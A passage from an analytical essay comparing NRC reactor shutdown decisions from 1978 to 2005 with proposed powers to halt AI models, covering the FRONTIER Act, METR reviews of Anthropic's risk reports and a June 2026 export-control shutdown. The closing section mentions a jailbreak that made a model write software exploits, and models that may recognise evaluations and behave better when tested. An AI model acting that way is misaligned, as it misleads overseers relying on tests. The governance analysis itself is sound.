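The NRC replied that it had perceived the risk at the five plants to be "as high or higher". A single earthquake could break a coolant pipe and also disable the emergency cooling, but the staff knew of no single event that would endanger a Babcock and Wilcox plant in this way. The accident at Three Mile Island had required several actions in a particular sequence, and the staff judged a repeat unlikely in the very short term.

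This part of the answer is weak because, although an accident that requires several failures is very unlikely if the failures are independent, this one had just happened, which was a reason to doubt that they were. The short period also reduced the risk at the five plants as much as at the others. Hart had asked about the first five weeks after the accident, and on Denton's figures, the chance that an earthquake stronger than the plant was designed for would strike a given site in that time was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

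The NRC's case was stronger when it listed what had changed at the Babcock and Wilcox plants. It had issued bulletins, and operators had trained to handle a loss of feedwater, the water that supplies the steam generators. The plants had reset their controls so that the reactor would shut down at a lower pressure and the relief valve would open at a higher one, which made the valve less likely to open. The staff also thought the auxiliary feedwater system would probably start if needed. Babcock and Wilcox had supplied calculations that were said to reproduce the accident and show good cooling in several similar cases.

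Operators could make most of these changes within days. Strengthening a thousand pipe supports would have taken longer, and in March nobody knew which supports needed it.

The NRC also treated the two groups of reactors less differently than Hart's question implied. According to a note in the NRC's answer, Commissioner Bradford agreed that the changes were prudent but reserved judgement until the staff finished a general review of feedwater failures. That review led to the temporary shutdown of all the other Babcock and Wilcox plants for more modifications. The NRC therefore shut down both groups, but it studied the problem at the Babcock and Wilcox plants first, whereas it studied the five reactors after shutting them down. It compared the two groups' risks only because Hart asked, months later, and it gave no figure for either.

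### Half the heat: Westinghouse's error of 1978

A year before the March orders, the NRC had let reactors keep running despite an error in another computer program that also understated the danger. The program calculated how hot the fuel would get in a loss-of-coolant accident. Federal rules required the cladding, the zirconium alloy tube around the fuel, to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Very hot zirconium reacts with water and gives off more heat. Westinghouse's program had counted only half of that heat, so it predicted temperatures that were too low.

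A Westinghouse customer pointed out the error on 21 March 1978, and Westinghouse told the NRC two days later. Preliminary estimates suggested that some plants would exceed the temperature limit if they ran at their highest permitted peaking factor, the ratio of the power at the hottest point in the core to the average. The NRC nevertheless decided promptly that the reactors could keep running.

The staff gave three reasons. Most plants ran well below the maximum peaking factor, and the difference would offset the error. Utilities had also simplified their calculations by leaving out favourable details of their plants. And new experiments indicated that the NRC's rules considerably overestimated the heat from the reaction, so a program that calculated less heat than the rules required was not necessarily far from the actual amount.

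The staff then worked out how much to lower each plant's limit. Two calculations by Westinghouse suggested that reducing the peaking factor by 0.14 to 0.17 would compensate for the error, and the staff rounded this up to 0.20. Westinghouse proposed three improvements to the rest of its model that would have cancelled much of the reduction. The staff refused to apply any of them to all plants, but gave partial credit for one of them where an owner had supplied a specific calculation. Owners also asked for credit for details such as the insulating effect of paint on the containment walls, and the staff accepted the requests it thought appropriate.

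On 3 April, 11 days after hearing of the error, the NRC staff telephoned the licensees with their new limits. Most limits changed little, according to the NRC's table for 21 reactors. North Anna's fell from 2.32 to 2.14, one of the largest cuts, while Surry's fell from 1.85 to 1.81 and Beaver Valley's from 2.32 to 2.31. Five reactors kept the same limit.

Three of the five reactors the NRC shut down in 1979 are therefore in this table. Both errors made plants appear safer than they were, broke a specific requirement and affected many plants through one firm's program. In both cases the owners offset a correction by making another part of the calculation less cautious, as Surry and Beaver Valley did with the soil model. But in 1978 they did this while the reactors were running, before anyone had completed corrected calculations for every plant. The staff relied on earlier studies of how the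 model responded to changes, and expected the final results to pass.

They could do this because they knew roughly how large the error was. The missing heat had a similar effect at every plant, whereas algebraic summation could overstate the load on one pipe and cancel it out on the next. Operators could also compensate for the missing heat by keeping the hottest part of the core cooler. The error did not make pipes more likely to break, so the weaker cooling would matter only if something else caused a loss-of-coolant accident.

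### Cracked pipes in the summer of 1983

In boiling water reactors, large stainless steel pipes recirculate water through the core. In March 1982 inspectors found extensive cracks near the welds of these pipes at Nine Mile Point 1, the first major cracking in large pipes at an American reactor. *Abnormal Occurrence Report to Congress for Third Quarter CY 1983* (Denton, 1983) listed 11 other reactors with defects as of mid-August 1983. Inspectors had examined 892 welds at those 11 reactors and found 201 defective. The worst case was Vermont Yankee, where 34 of 60 welds were defective. Inspectors had found no cracks at five more reactors.

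Another five had not yet had the inspection: Browns Ferry 3, Brunswick 2, Dresden 3, Pilgrim and Quad Cities 2. Their owners planned to do it between August 1983 and January 1984. In mid-July the commissioners ordered the owners to shut the reactors down within 30 days, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Denton had warned that unchecked corrosion could cause a major leak and a meltdown. NZPA's *N-reactors must close* cited an unnamed source who said the operators had turned down repeated requests to shut down voluntarily.

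The order did not last. The State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, which indexes newspaper headlines, lists "NRC to shut Brunswick unit for check" on 15 July and "NRC backs off order" the next day. On 21 July the staff instead asked the owners in writing to justify running their reactors until the inspections were complete. The staff met with the owners on 8 and 9 August.

These discussions included the cost of inspecting earlier, although Denton had told reporters in 1979 that the NRC could not consider such costs.

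According to the NRC's order for Brunswick 2, the reactor's owner argued that an ultrasonic test and a leak test in February, together with the minor findings at Brunswick 1, gave no reason for an immediate shutdown. The Brunswick 1 findings did lend the argument some support, since inspectors had found defects in only three of 32 welds there. The comparison was even more favorable for Quad Cities 2, because Quad Cities 1 had no cracks.

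Denton signed new orders on 26 August. NRC's *IGSCC Inspection Order Confirming Shutdown* (1983) confirmed an agreement to shut down Quad Cities 2 by 4 September. At Browns Ferry 3, the NRC based the shutdown date and temporary precautions on promises the owner had made in a letter a week earlier.

At Quad Cities 2 the operators had to check for leaks every four hours until the shutdown, and stop the reactor if leakage exceeded a limit and came from a cracked pipe. The owner also had to give its operators refresher training and put off planned maintenance that would disable emergency cooling. These precautions were sensible for a cracked pipe, which may leak before it breaks, but a pipe support that is too weak for an earthquake gives no such warning.

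The evidence resembled that about Surry in 1979. Denton inferred that the five reactors might have cracks because similar reactors had them, and wrote that Quad Cities 2 "may not fully satisfy" the NRC's design criteria. He had much more evidence than in 1979, when he had partial results from one plant, and this time inspectors had found physical cracks in steel. Yet the final orders came six weeks after the first attempt and mostly confirmed an agreement. Because of the inspection results, NRC's *Inspections of BWR Stainless Steel Piping (Generic Letter No. 84-11)* (1984) called for a continuing programme of similar inspections at all operating boiling water reactors.

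Denton's memorandum also records that in October 1983 the NRC ordered Turkey Point 4 to be kept in hot shutdown, although its licence called for cold shutdown, because only one of the two systems for removing heat after shutdown was working. Cold shutdown, which the NRC had required in March 1979, is therefore not always the safest state available.

### The sump at D. C. Cook

In September 1997, both reactors at the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan shut down over a design flaw that had caused no accident. An NRC inspection team had found it by comparing the design with the rules. Lochbaum (2018) explains how the flaw worked in *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*.

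If a pipe broke, emergency pumps would first send water to the reactor from storage tanks. Before the tanks ran dry, operators would switch the pumps to a sump inside the containment, where the spilled water was supposed to collect. But the water had to fill other spaces first, including one where it had to rise nearly 21 feet before it could reach the sump through a hole in the wall. A large break would release enough steam and melt enough of the ice stored in the containment to fill all these spaces in time. After a small break, the tanks might empty before enough water reached the sump, and the core could then lose its cooling and melt.

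The flaw had gone unnoticed for two decades. Like the 1979 error, it meant that a certain kind of accident would have disabled the protection against it. The second emergency pump would not have helped if it drew on the same empty sump. The owner fixed the flaw by drilling holes low in two walls, and paid a $500,000 fine for this and other problems. Five of the consultants on the inspection team came from Stone and Webster.

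The inspection began with a complaint about a different plant. In August 1995 an engineer and a campaign group reported that Millstone 1 in Connecticut was handling used fuel against the rules. The NRC confirmed this, looked at the owner's other reactors, and then sent teams to plants elsewhere. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, approved of these steps and of the two years they took. He wrote that shutting every reactor after the first complaint until its owner proved it sound would have been over-regulation.

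By that test, the March orders fall somewhere in between. Denton stopped four reactors before anyone had checked their pipes, but he knew that their designers had used the same faulty program. The complaint about Millstone gave the NRC a much weaker reason to suspect any particular reactor elsewhere.

### Davis-Besse, 2001

The NRC came within days of ordering a shutdown at Davis-Besse in Ohio, then accepted a later date. It was concerned about possible cracks in the 69 nozzles, or tubes, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and hold the control rod drives. Early in 2001, workers at Oconee 3 in South Carolina had found two nozzles with cracks running almost halfway around them. If such a crack grew far enough, pressure could throw the nozzle out of the lid, and coolant would escape through the hole.

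In a bulletin of 3 August 2001, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a delay. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

On 21 November, Travers sent the commissioners *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* (2001), which included a finished order that would have shut down FirstEnergy's reactor by the end of the year. Ten of the highly susceptible plants had recently inspected their nozzles, and nine had found cracks. All six other reactors built by Babcock and Wilcox had leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy had never inspected all of its nozzles by a method the NRC considered adequate. In 2000, deposits of boric acid from the reactor coolant had hidden 24 nozzles from view, and nobody had ever examined four of the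 reactor's nozzles.

This was a much stronger inference from similar plants than the one about Surry. But the staff thought they needed more evidence to prove a breach of the licence, which required a shutdown if coolant leaked through the reactor's pressure boundary. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, calls this a "Catch-22". The NRC wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown on that ground, but it could get the proof only by shutting the reactor down to inspect it. The staff therefore based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition.

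At the end of November the staff told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, to dedicate an operator to starting emergency cooling, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but later learned that the operator would have other duties.

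### A risk estimate that left out the corrosion

Unlike Denton in March 1979, the staff had a risk estimate. They put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss-of-coolant accident at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

or about 1 in 18,500. For the seven weeks of extra operation the NRC gave a figure of 1 in 200,000, although simply taking seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure gives about 1 in 140,000.

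| | Added chance of core damage per reactor per year |
|---|---:|
| Level above which NRC guidance in 2001 generally ruled out a licence change | 1 in 100,000 |
| The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse | 1 in 18,500 |
| The NRC's estimate for the earthquake deficiencies found in 1979 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,700 |

The estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times the level in the guidance. NRC officials told GAO that the extra risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks and the agency had allowed higher levels elsewhere. But guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits set a separate ceiling of 1 in 2 million, and the estimated extra risk over the seven weeks was ten times that.

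By the NRC's estimates, the reactors shut down in 1979 were two to three times as dangerous as Davis-Besse, and without the shutdown order they would have run for months while engineers redid the calculations. This partly explains the different decisions, but the NRC made its 1979 estimate after the order. The numbers are also too rough for a factor of two or three to mean much. GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown the Davis-Besse figure to be so uncertain that its value was questionable.

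Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002 as agreed. On 7 March its owner found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Boric acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the coolant, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC did not let the reactor restart until March 2004.

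The staff's estimate had not included corrosion. According to GAO, the staff seem to have believed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave harmless dry deposits. The consultants replied that French plants had already found corrosion of this kind and that published tests were available. The NRC itself had concluded in a 1994 internal memorandum that a leak could corrode the lid, but it expected serious damage to take at least six to nine years, so it did not treat cracking as urgent.

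The Davis-Besse case is a warning against the remedy proposed in the previous section, that the NRC should have done a calculation in 1979. At Davis-Besse, the staff carefully multiplied two probabilities for one kind of failure while a different kind was damaging the reactor vessel. A calculation in 1979 would have been better than none, but it would have covered only the failures that the people doing it had thought of.

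### The quarrel over the decision

In a December 2002 report, the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it seemed to have set an unreasonably high standard by demanding absolute proof of a safety problem. He also reported that Denton's successor as director had said he never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

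Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, calling most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the bulletin had always allowed an owner to justify a later date, and that no senior official remembered the director expressing such doubts. The experts, he said, had agreed unanimously that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern, and the cracks, when inspectors saw them, were of the size and type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about.

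The claim of unanimity is doubtful. Steven Long, an NRC analyst, told the commissioners that he was one of three staff members who had voted for the order in a show of hands, and that managers had greatly outnumbered technical reviewers in the room. GAO also found that some staff were worried about the delay, although none had told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle.

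GAO could not determine whether the NRC had made its decision for financial reasons, because the NRC had kept no record of the decision meeting and had taken a year to send FirstEnergy an explanation. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented its reasoning earlier.

Meserve was right that the staff could not have taken into account a cavity they did not know existed, but they wanted the inspection because they did not know the condition of the lid. An inspection in December would have found the cavity about two months earlier. The case for shutting down Davis-Besse was in one respect stronger than the case for shutting down Surry, because nobody could properly examine the nozzles until the reactor was off, whereas Stone and Webster could redo most of its calculations while Surry was running.

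FirstEnergy bears part of the blame. In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) cited its own task force's finding that the company's answers to the bulletin were inaccurate. The task force thought the NRC might have discovered the damage a few months sooner with accurate information.

After the discovery, the NRC ordered the owners of all American pressurized water reactors to examine the bare metal of their vessel lids, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, and a quarter of a century after the March orders it still had none. For Davis-Besse, the staff had used the guidance for reviewing licence amendments, which lists five safety principles but does not explain how to weigh them. In September 2001 the staff had concluded that the plant met only one of the five, and GAO found no analysis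 of how FirstEnergy's offer had changed that.

### General Electric's safety limit

The slowest correction followed an error that General Electric reported in March 2005. The error concerned a rule against running a boiling water reactor above 25% power when the pressure in its vessel is below 785 pounds per square inch. The rule keeps the reactor within the conditions for which engineers have calculated that the fuel will stay cool enough.

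If a pressure regulator fails, it can open the steam valves and let the pressure fall quickly. General Electric's older programs predicted that rising water in the vessel would trip the turbine and shut down the reactor. A newer program predicted that the shutdown would come later, after the pressure had fallen low enough to close the main steam valves. The reactor could then briefly be outside the conditions the calculations covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) wrote in a critical account that the fuel might or might not suffer damage.

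In July 2006 the industry asked the NRC to deal with the problem by changing the explanatory text that accompanies the limit, so that reactors could briefly exceed it. The NRC refused in August 2007. Its staff were concerned that fuel could suffer some damage if the failure happened near full power, and that operators might not have time to respond. But the reactors kept running with the old limit, and the industry pursued the idea until April 2012.

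Owners then began to apply for amendments that lowered the pressure in the rule, to about 685 pounds per square inch for most plants. The NRC granted the first in October 2014, more than nine years after General Electric's report. FitzPatrick, which the March 1979 orders had kept shut for five months, got its amendment in February 2015. By UCS's count, 28 of 34 reactors had amendments by the end of October 2017. Two of the other six used another company's fuel and may not have had the problem.

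The stakes were lower than in 1979 because the event would not have broken a pipe or disabled emergency cooling. The worst outcome the NRC described was damage to some of the fuel. That was a good reason not to shut down most of the country's boiling water reactors, but it was a poor reason to take a decade to correct a known error in one of their four safety limits.

### How unusual the 1979 order was

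Reactors often stopped for safety reasons. The NRC told Hart that when it compared the costs of nuclear and coal power, it assumed nuclear units would be shut down unexpectedly at least 9% of the time, including for safety concerns. Reactors also stopped over defects that had caused no accident, as the pipe cracks and D. C. Cook show. Brunswick's two reactors had also stopped over the same summation error.

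The March order was unusually quick and broad, and in none of the other cases did the NRC act so fast with so little direct evidence about most of the plants. Within a week of learning what the program did, the NRC had forced four utilities to shut down their reactors or keep them off, based on results from only one of the utilities and without negotiating with any of them. The nearest parallel is the order of July 1983, which also covered five reactors and relied on evidence from other reactors, but the NRC backed away from that order almost immediately.

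The cases suggest that the NRC was most likely to stop a reactor quickly when the defect clearly breached a fixed criterion, when a single cause could both start an accident and disable the backups, and when nobody could offer an effective interim precaution. All three conditions applied at Beaver Valley in March 1979, and Denton presumed that they applied at the other four plants. A breach alone was not enough, as the 1978 case shows. Westinghouse's program plainly broke the rules, but the accident and the weakened cooling had separate causes, and operators could lower the peaking factor as a precaution. In the 1983 case, operators could watch for leaks.

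These cases are too few to make this pattern a rule, and Davis-Besse qualifies the part about precautions. The NRC staff accepted measures there that did little to make the reactor safer but still helped keep it running for seven more weeks. In March 1979 the utilities had no comparable measures to offer.

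## What the case shows about halting AI systems on evaluation results

Writers on AI regulation have often drawn on nuclear power. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of their work, some study the NRC's structure and powers as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator. They also borrow from nuclear safety the idea that developers should have to show their activities keep certain risks below set limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the NRC as one of three models for licensing the most advanced AI, alongside the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines, and argues that such licensing would be constitutional. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel among the industries it examines, mostly because of how nuclear law handles liability for very large accidents.

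These works deal mainly with licensing, safety arguments and liability. None of them contains the comparison below with the March 1979 shutdown.

### Evidence of danger and the loss of evidence for safety

A regulator might halt an AI model because a test shows that it is dangerous, for example that it helps a user design a weapon, or because the evidence for its safety turns out to be faulty. In March 1979 the NRC acted mainly for the second reason, although it also had some direct evidence of danger at Beaver Valley.

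A faulty safety calculation leaves a system's safety as uncertain as it was before, so what should happen next depends on who has the burden of proving that the system is safe. In 1979 the reactors' owners had that burden, because their licences depended on the faulty calculations. The United States does not license AI models, so a developer whose safety tests turn out to be worthless can no longer cite them as evidence, but it does not lose a licence. In this respect, AI developers are more like the owner of Yankee Rowe, which had never had to provide an earthquake calculation.

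Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides a recent example. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Three reviewers from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was probably low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

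Denton was in a similar position in March 1979, with general reasons to think the pipes were strong but no valid calculation. He did not rely on those reasons to keep the reactors running, whereas the METR reviewers relied on the models' limits to reach their best guess. Those limits are also less lasting reassurance than a steel pipe's spare strength, which stays roughly the same from year to year, because developers keep releasing more capable models.

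METR had also criticised the company's previous report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Neither review obliged Anthropic to stop anything, since METR has no legal power over it.

An argument can be too weak without containing an error like the one in Stone and Webster's program. A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 is a closer match to 1979. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. It then raised its estimate of the risk that its models would help somebody make known chemical or biological weapons, though it still rated that risk no higher than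 "low". As with the pipes, people had relied on a protection that was weaker than they believed, and nobody had been hurt.

### Present and proposed powers

A federal order has already led a company to shut down two AI models. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

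Maldonado (2026) writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that officials acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. With it, a user could get Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could reproduce it on other models already in use. After a 19-day dispute, Fable 5 returned to general use and Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American institutions. The jailbreak provided both reasons for a halt, because it was evidence that the model could help an attacker and it cast doubt on the safeguards meant to prevent this.

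Export controls were an indirect way to halt a model, but no state offers an obvious alternative. The main state laws on advanced AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes these laws as closely related to the bill's rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to suspend a model.

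The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It lets the European Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.

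The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from the developer's control.

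The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

The bill would require much less if the evidence for safety proved faulty. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. If the verifier later decided that a favourable finding was "no longer valid", it would have seven days to report this to the government and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to describe how it would respond. The model could stay in service throughout, unless the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the verifier would have to refer the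 matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Congress has been slow to act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

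A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an incident such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match those in the FRONTIER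 Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. After criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

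### Whether the March 1979 evidence would have been enough

The table applies each standard to what Denton knew on 13 March 1979. It covers only how much evidence each standard requires, even though the AI laws list kinds of harm that a reactor cannot cause.

| Power | What the government must have | Denton's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rule used in 1979 | A finding that public health or safety requires immediate action | Enough |
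| EU AI Act, measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation raising serious and substantiated concern | Probably enough for Beaver Valley, doubtful for the other four |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Not enough |
| Anthropic's draft | Proof to a court of a foreseeable and imminent risk | Almost certainly not enough |

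The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to judge because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is a long way off, so a running reactor with weak pipes would qualify. But in ordinary English, an earthquake that comes once in a thousand years or more is not imminent, and a court might well read the bill that way. The difference matters for AI too, since a developer might run a badly understood model for months before anything went wrong, if anything ever did.

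Under Anthropic's draft, the case against Surry would have been especially weak. The government would have had no recalculated stresses for any pipe there. The judge could not have deferred to the NRC staff's opinion and would have had to consider what the shutdown cost.

The FRONTIER Act's time limits might have changed the outcome more than its evidence standard would have. Under those limits, the NRC's provisional orders would have lapsed by 27 April and the final orders that replaced them by 26 July. Maine Yankee was running before then, but to keep Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick and Surry 1 shut, the agency would have needed new findings based on what it knew in July. By then its staff had seen how few of the repairs at Surry 1 were due to the old formula, so they would have found it hard to show that the danger was imminent. The limits would have allowed a quick shutdown on thin evidence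 in March but required the NRC to justify keeping the plants shut in the summer, when its case was much weaker.

### What else the 1979 order needed

The 1979 order was workable partly because the NRC had legal power, and partly because it could check the pipes against a stress limit in the ASME code. ASME has revised its code, but no licensee could change the limit by itself. AI developers mostly set their own limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, but each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between its risk reports of February and August 2026, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons for the changes.

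It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning should come before the danger. Crossing such a threshold is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but would not by itself justify a shutdown.

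The government's own benchmark in the FRONTIER Act would be no easier to apply. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This improves on the NRC's approach in 1979, when it declined to consider costs, but two competent verifiers could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

In 1979 other people could repeat the stress calculations, as Brookhaven did for a pipe from Maine Yankee. AI evaluators can also repeat some tests. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Such tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence of safety once the model can solve most of them.

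The argument about misalignment is harder still to repeat. It has eight main claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone undetected. Anthropic supports that claim partly with its experience of earlier models, which outsiders cannot rerun as they could a stress program. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use, which was not a concern with the pipes that Brookhaven's engineers analysed.

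Outsiders also need the data. The NRC got Stone and Webster's programs despite the firm's policy of secrecy, and it could demand listings from other companies. METR has to work with what developers agree to share. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but other specialists cannot check conclusions without the evidence behind them.

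The FRONTIER Act would help here. Verifiers would see unredacted material, and the government could get their full reports on request. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce an earlier AI evaluation result, which is roughly what Brookhaven did for the pipes.

The NRC could also find the other plants that shared the flaw, although it did so only after the first five shutdowns. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against one model would normally extend to modified versions of it and to later models trained largely on its outputs. That is a good way to trace a defect that one model passes to another, but it would miss a mistake like the one in 1979, which several firms had made in separately written programs. If an evaluation method proved faulty, a regulator would need to know every developer that had relied on it, including those whose models had nothing else in common.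 It could probably find out by asking all developers directly, as the NRC asked plant operators in its bulletin.

In the Fable 5 dispute, if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak worked on other models, the Commerce Department had stopped one company's products and left the same weakness in place elsewhere. The NRC also began by stopping five reactors, but it then questioned the rest of the industry.

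The 1979 orders specified what the licensees had to do to restart. The Commerce Department published no such conditions in June 2026. Maldonado writes that officials presented their evidence verbally and settled the dispute through private letters, so other developers could not learn what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. The FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the criteria for lifting it, and would require the Secretary to lift it once the developer met them. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no comparable requirements.

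The condition for lifting a halt may be easy to state but hard to meet. In March 1979 a better program already existed, and the engineers mostly needed time to run it. An AI developer can often fix a faulty safeguard similarly, by closing the gap and testing again. But there is no accepted method yet for showing that a very capable model is not misaligned, so if a regulator halted a model until its developer produced adequate evidence of this, the halt could last indefinitely.

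### Halting without proof of harm

ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants developers to carry the burden of proof from the start. It proposes requiring a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting systems down. A licensing regulator could then order a shutdown, as the NRC did, because the developer's evidence no longer held up, without having to show that the model was about to hurt anyone.

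A licence requirement would at least make every developer produce safety evidence. At present, a developer that publishes a long safety argument gives its critics more to find fault with than one that publishes little. If the government halted models only when published evidence proved faulty, companies would have a reason to publish less. Maldonado similarly worries that companies will share less about their models' weaknesses if the government responds with recalls.

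Opponents of Anthropic's draft think it moves in the wrong direction. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, points out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. This is a serious fault in the draft, and the opposite of the NRC's mistake in 1979, when the agency did not consider the cost of its shutdown.

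Involving a judge still has some merit. The Commerce Department had just taken Anthropic's two newest models away from every user on evidence that it never published, and a court would at least have made it put its case in writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer get a hearing within 30 days of applying. The Secretary would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

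The objection that AI evaluations are too immature is strongest when a regulator treats a test result as proof of danger, because an unreliable test may raise a false alarm and a company may lose its main product as a result. But anyone who thinks the methods are too poor to justify stopping a model cannot consistently accept a developer's good results from the same methods as strong grounds for running it. If neither side has good evidence, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Poor methods will keep many harmless models out of use if the developer has to prove safety, and will let some harmful ones through if the government has to prove danger.

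Halts can also cause harm. Maldonado mentions hospitals, companies and researchers that were using Fable 5 when it went offline, and expects cautious customers to divide their work among several suppliers. In 1979 other power stations could make up for the lost reactors, but a hospital that has built its procedures around one model may have no tested substitute. Using several suppliers costs money, but it would make a later halt less harmful by providing something like an electricity grid's spare capacity. It would help less if several suppliers' models shared the same flaw.

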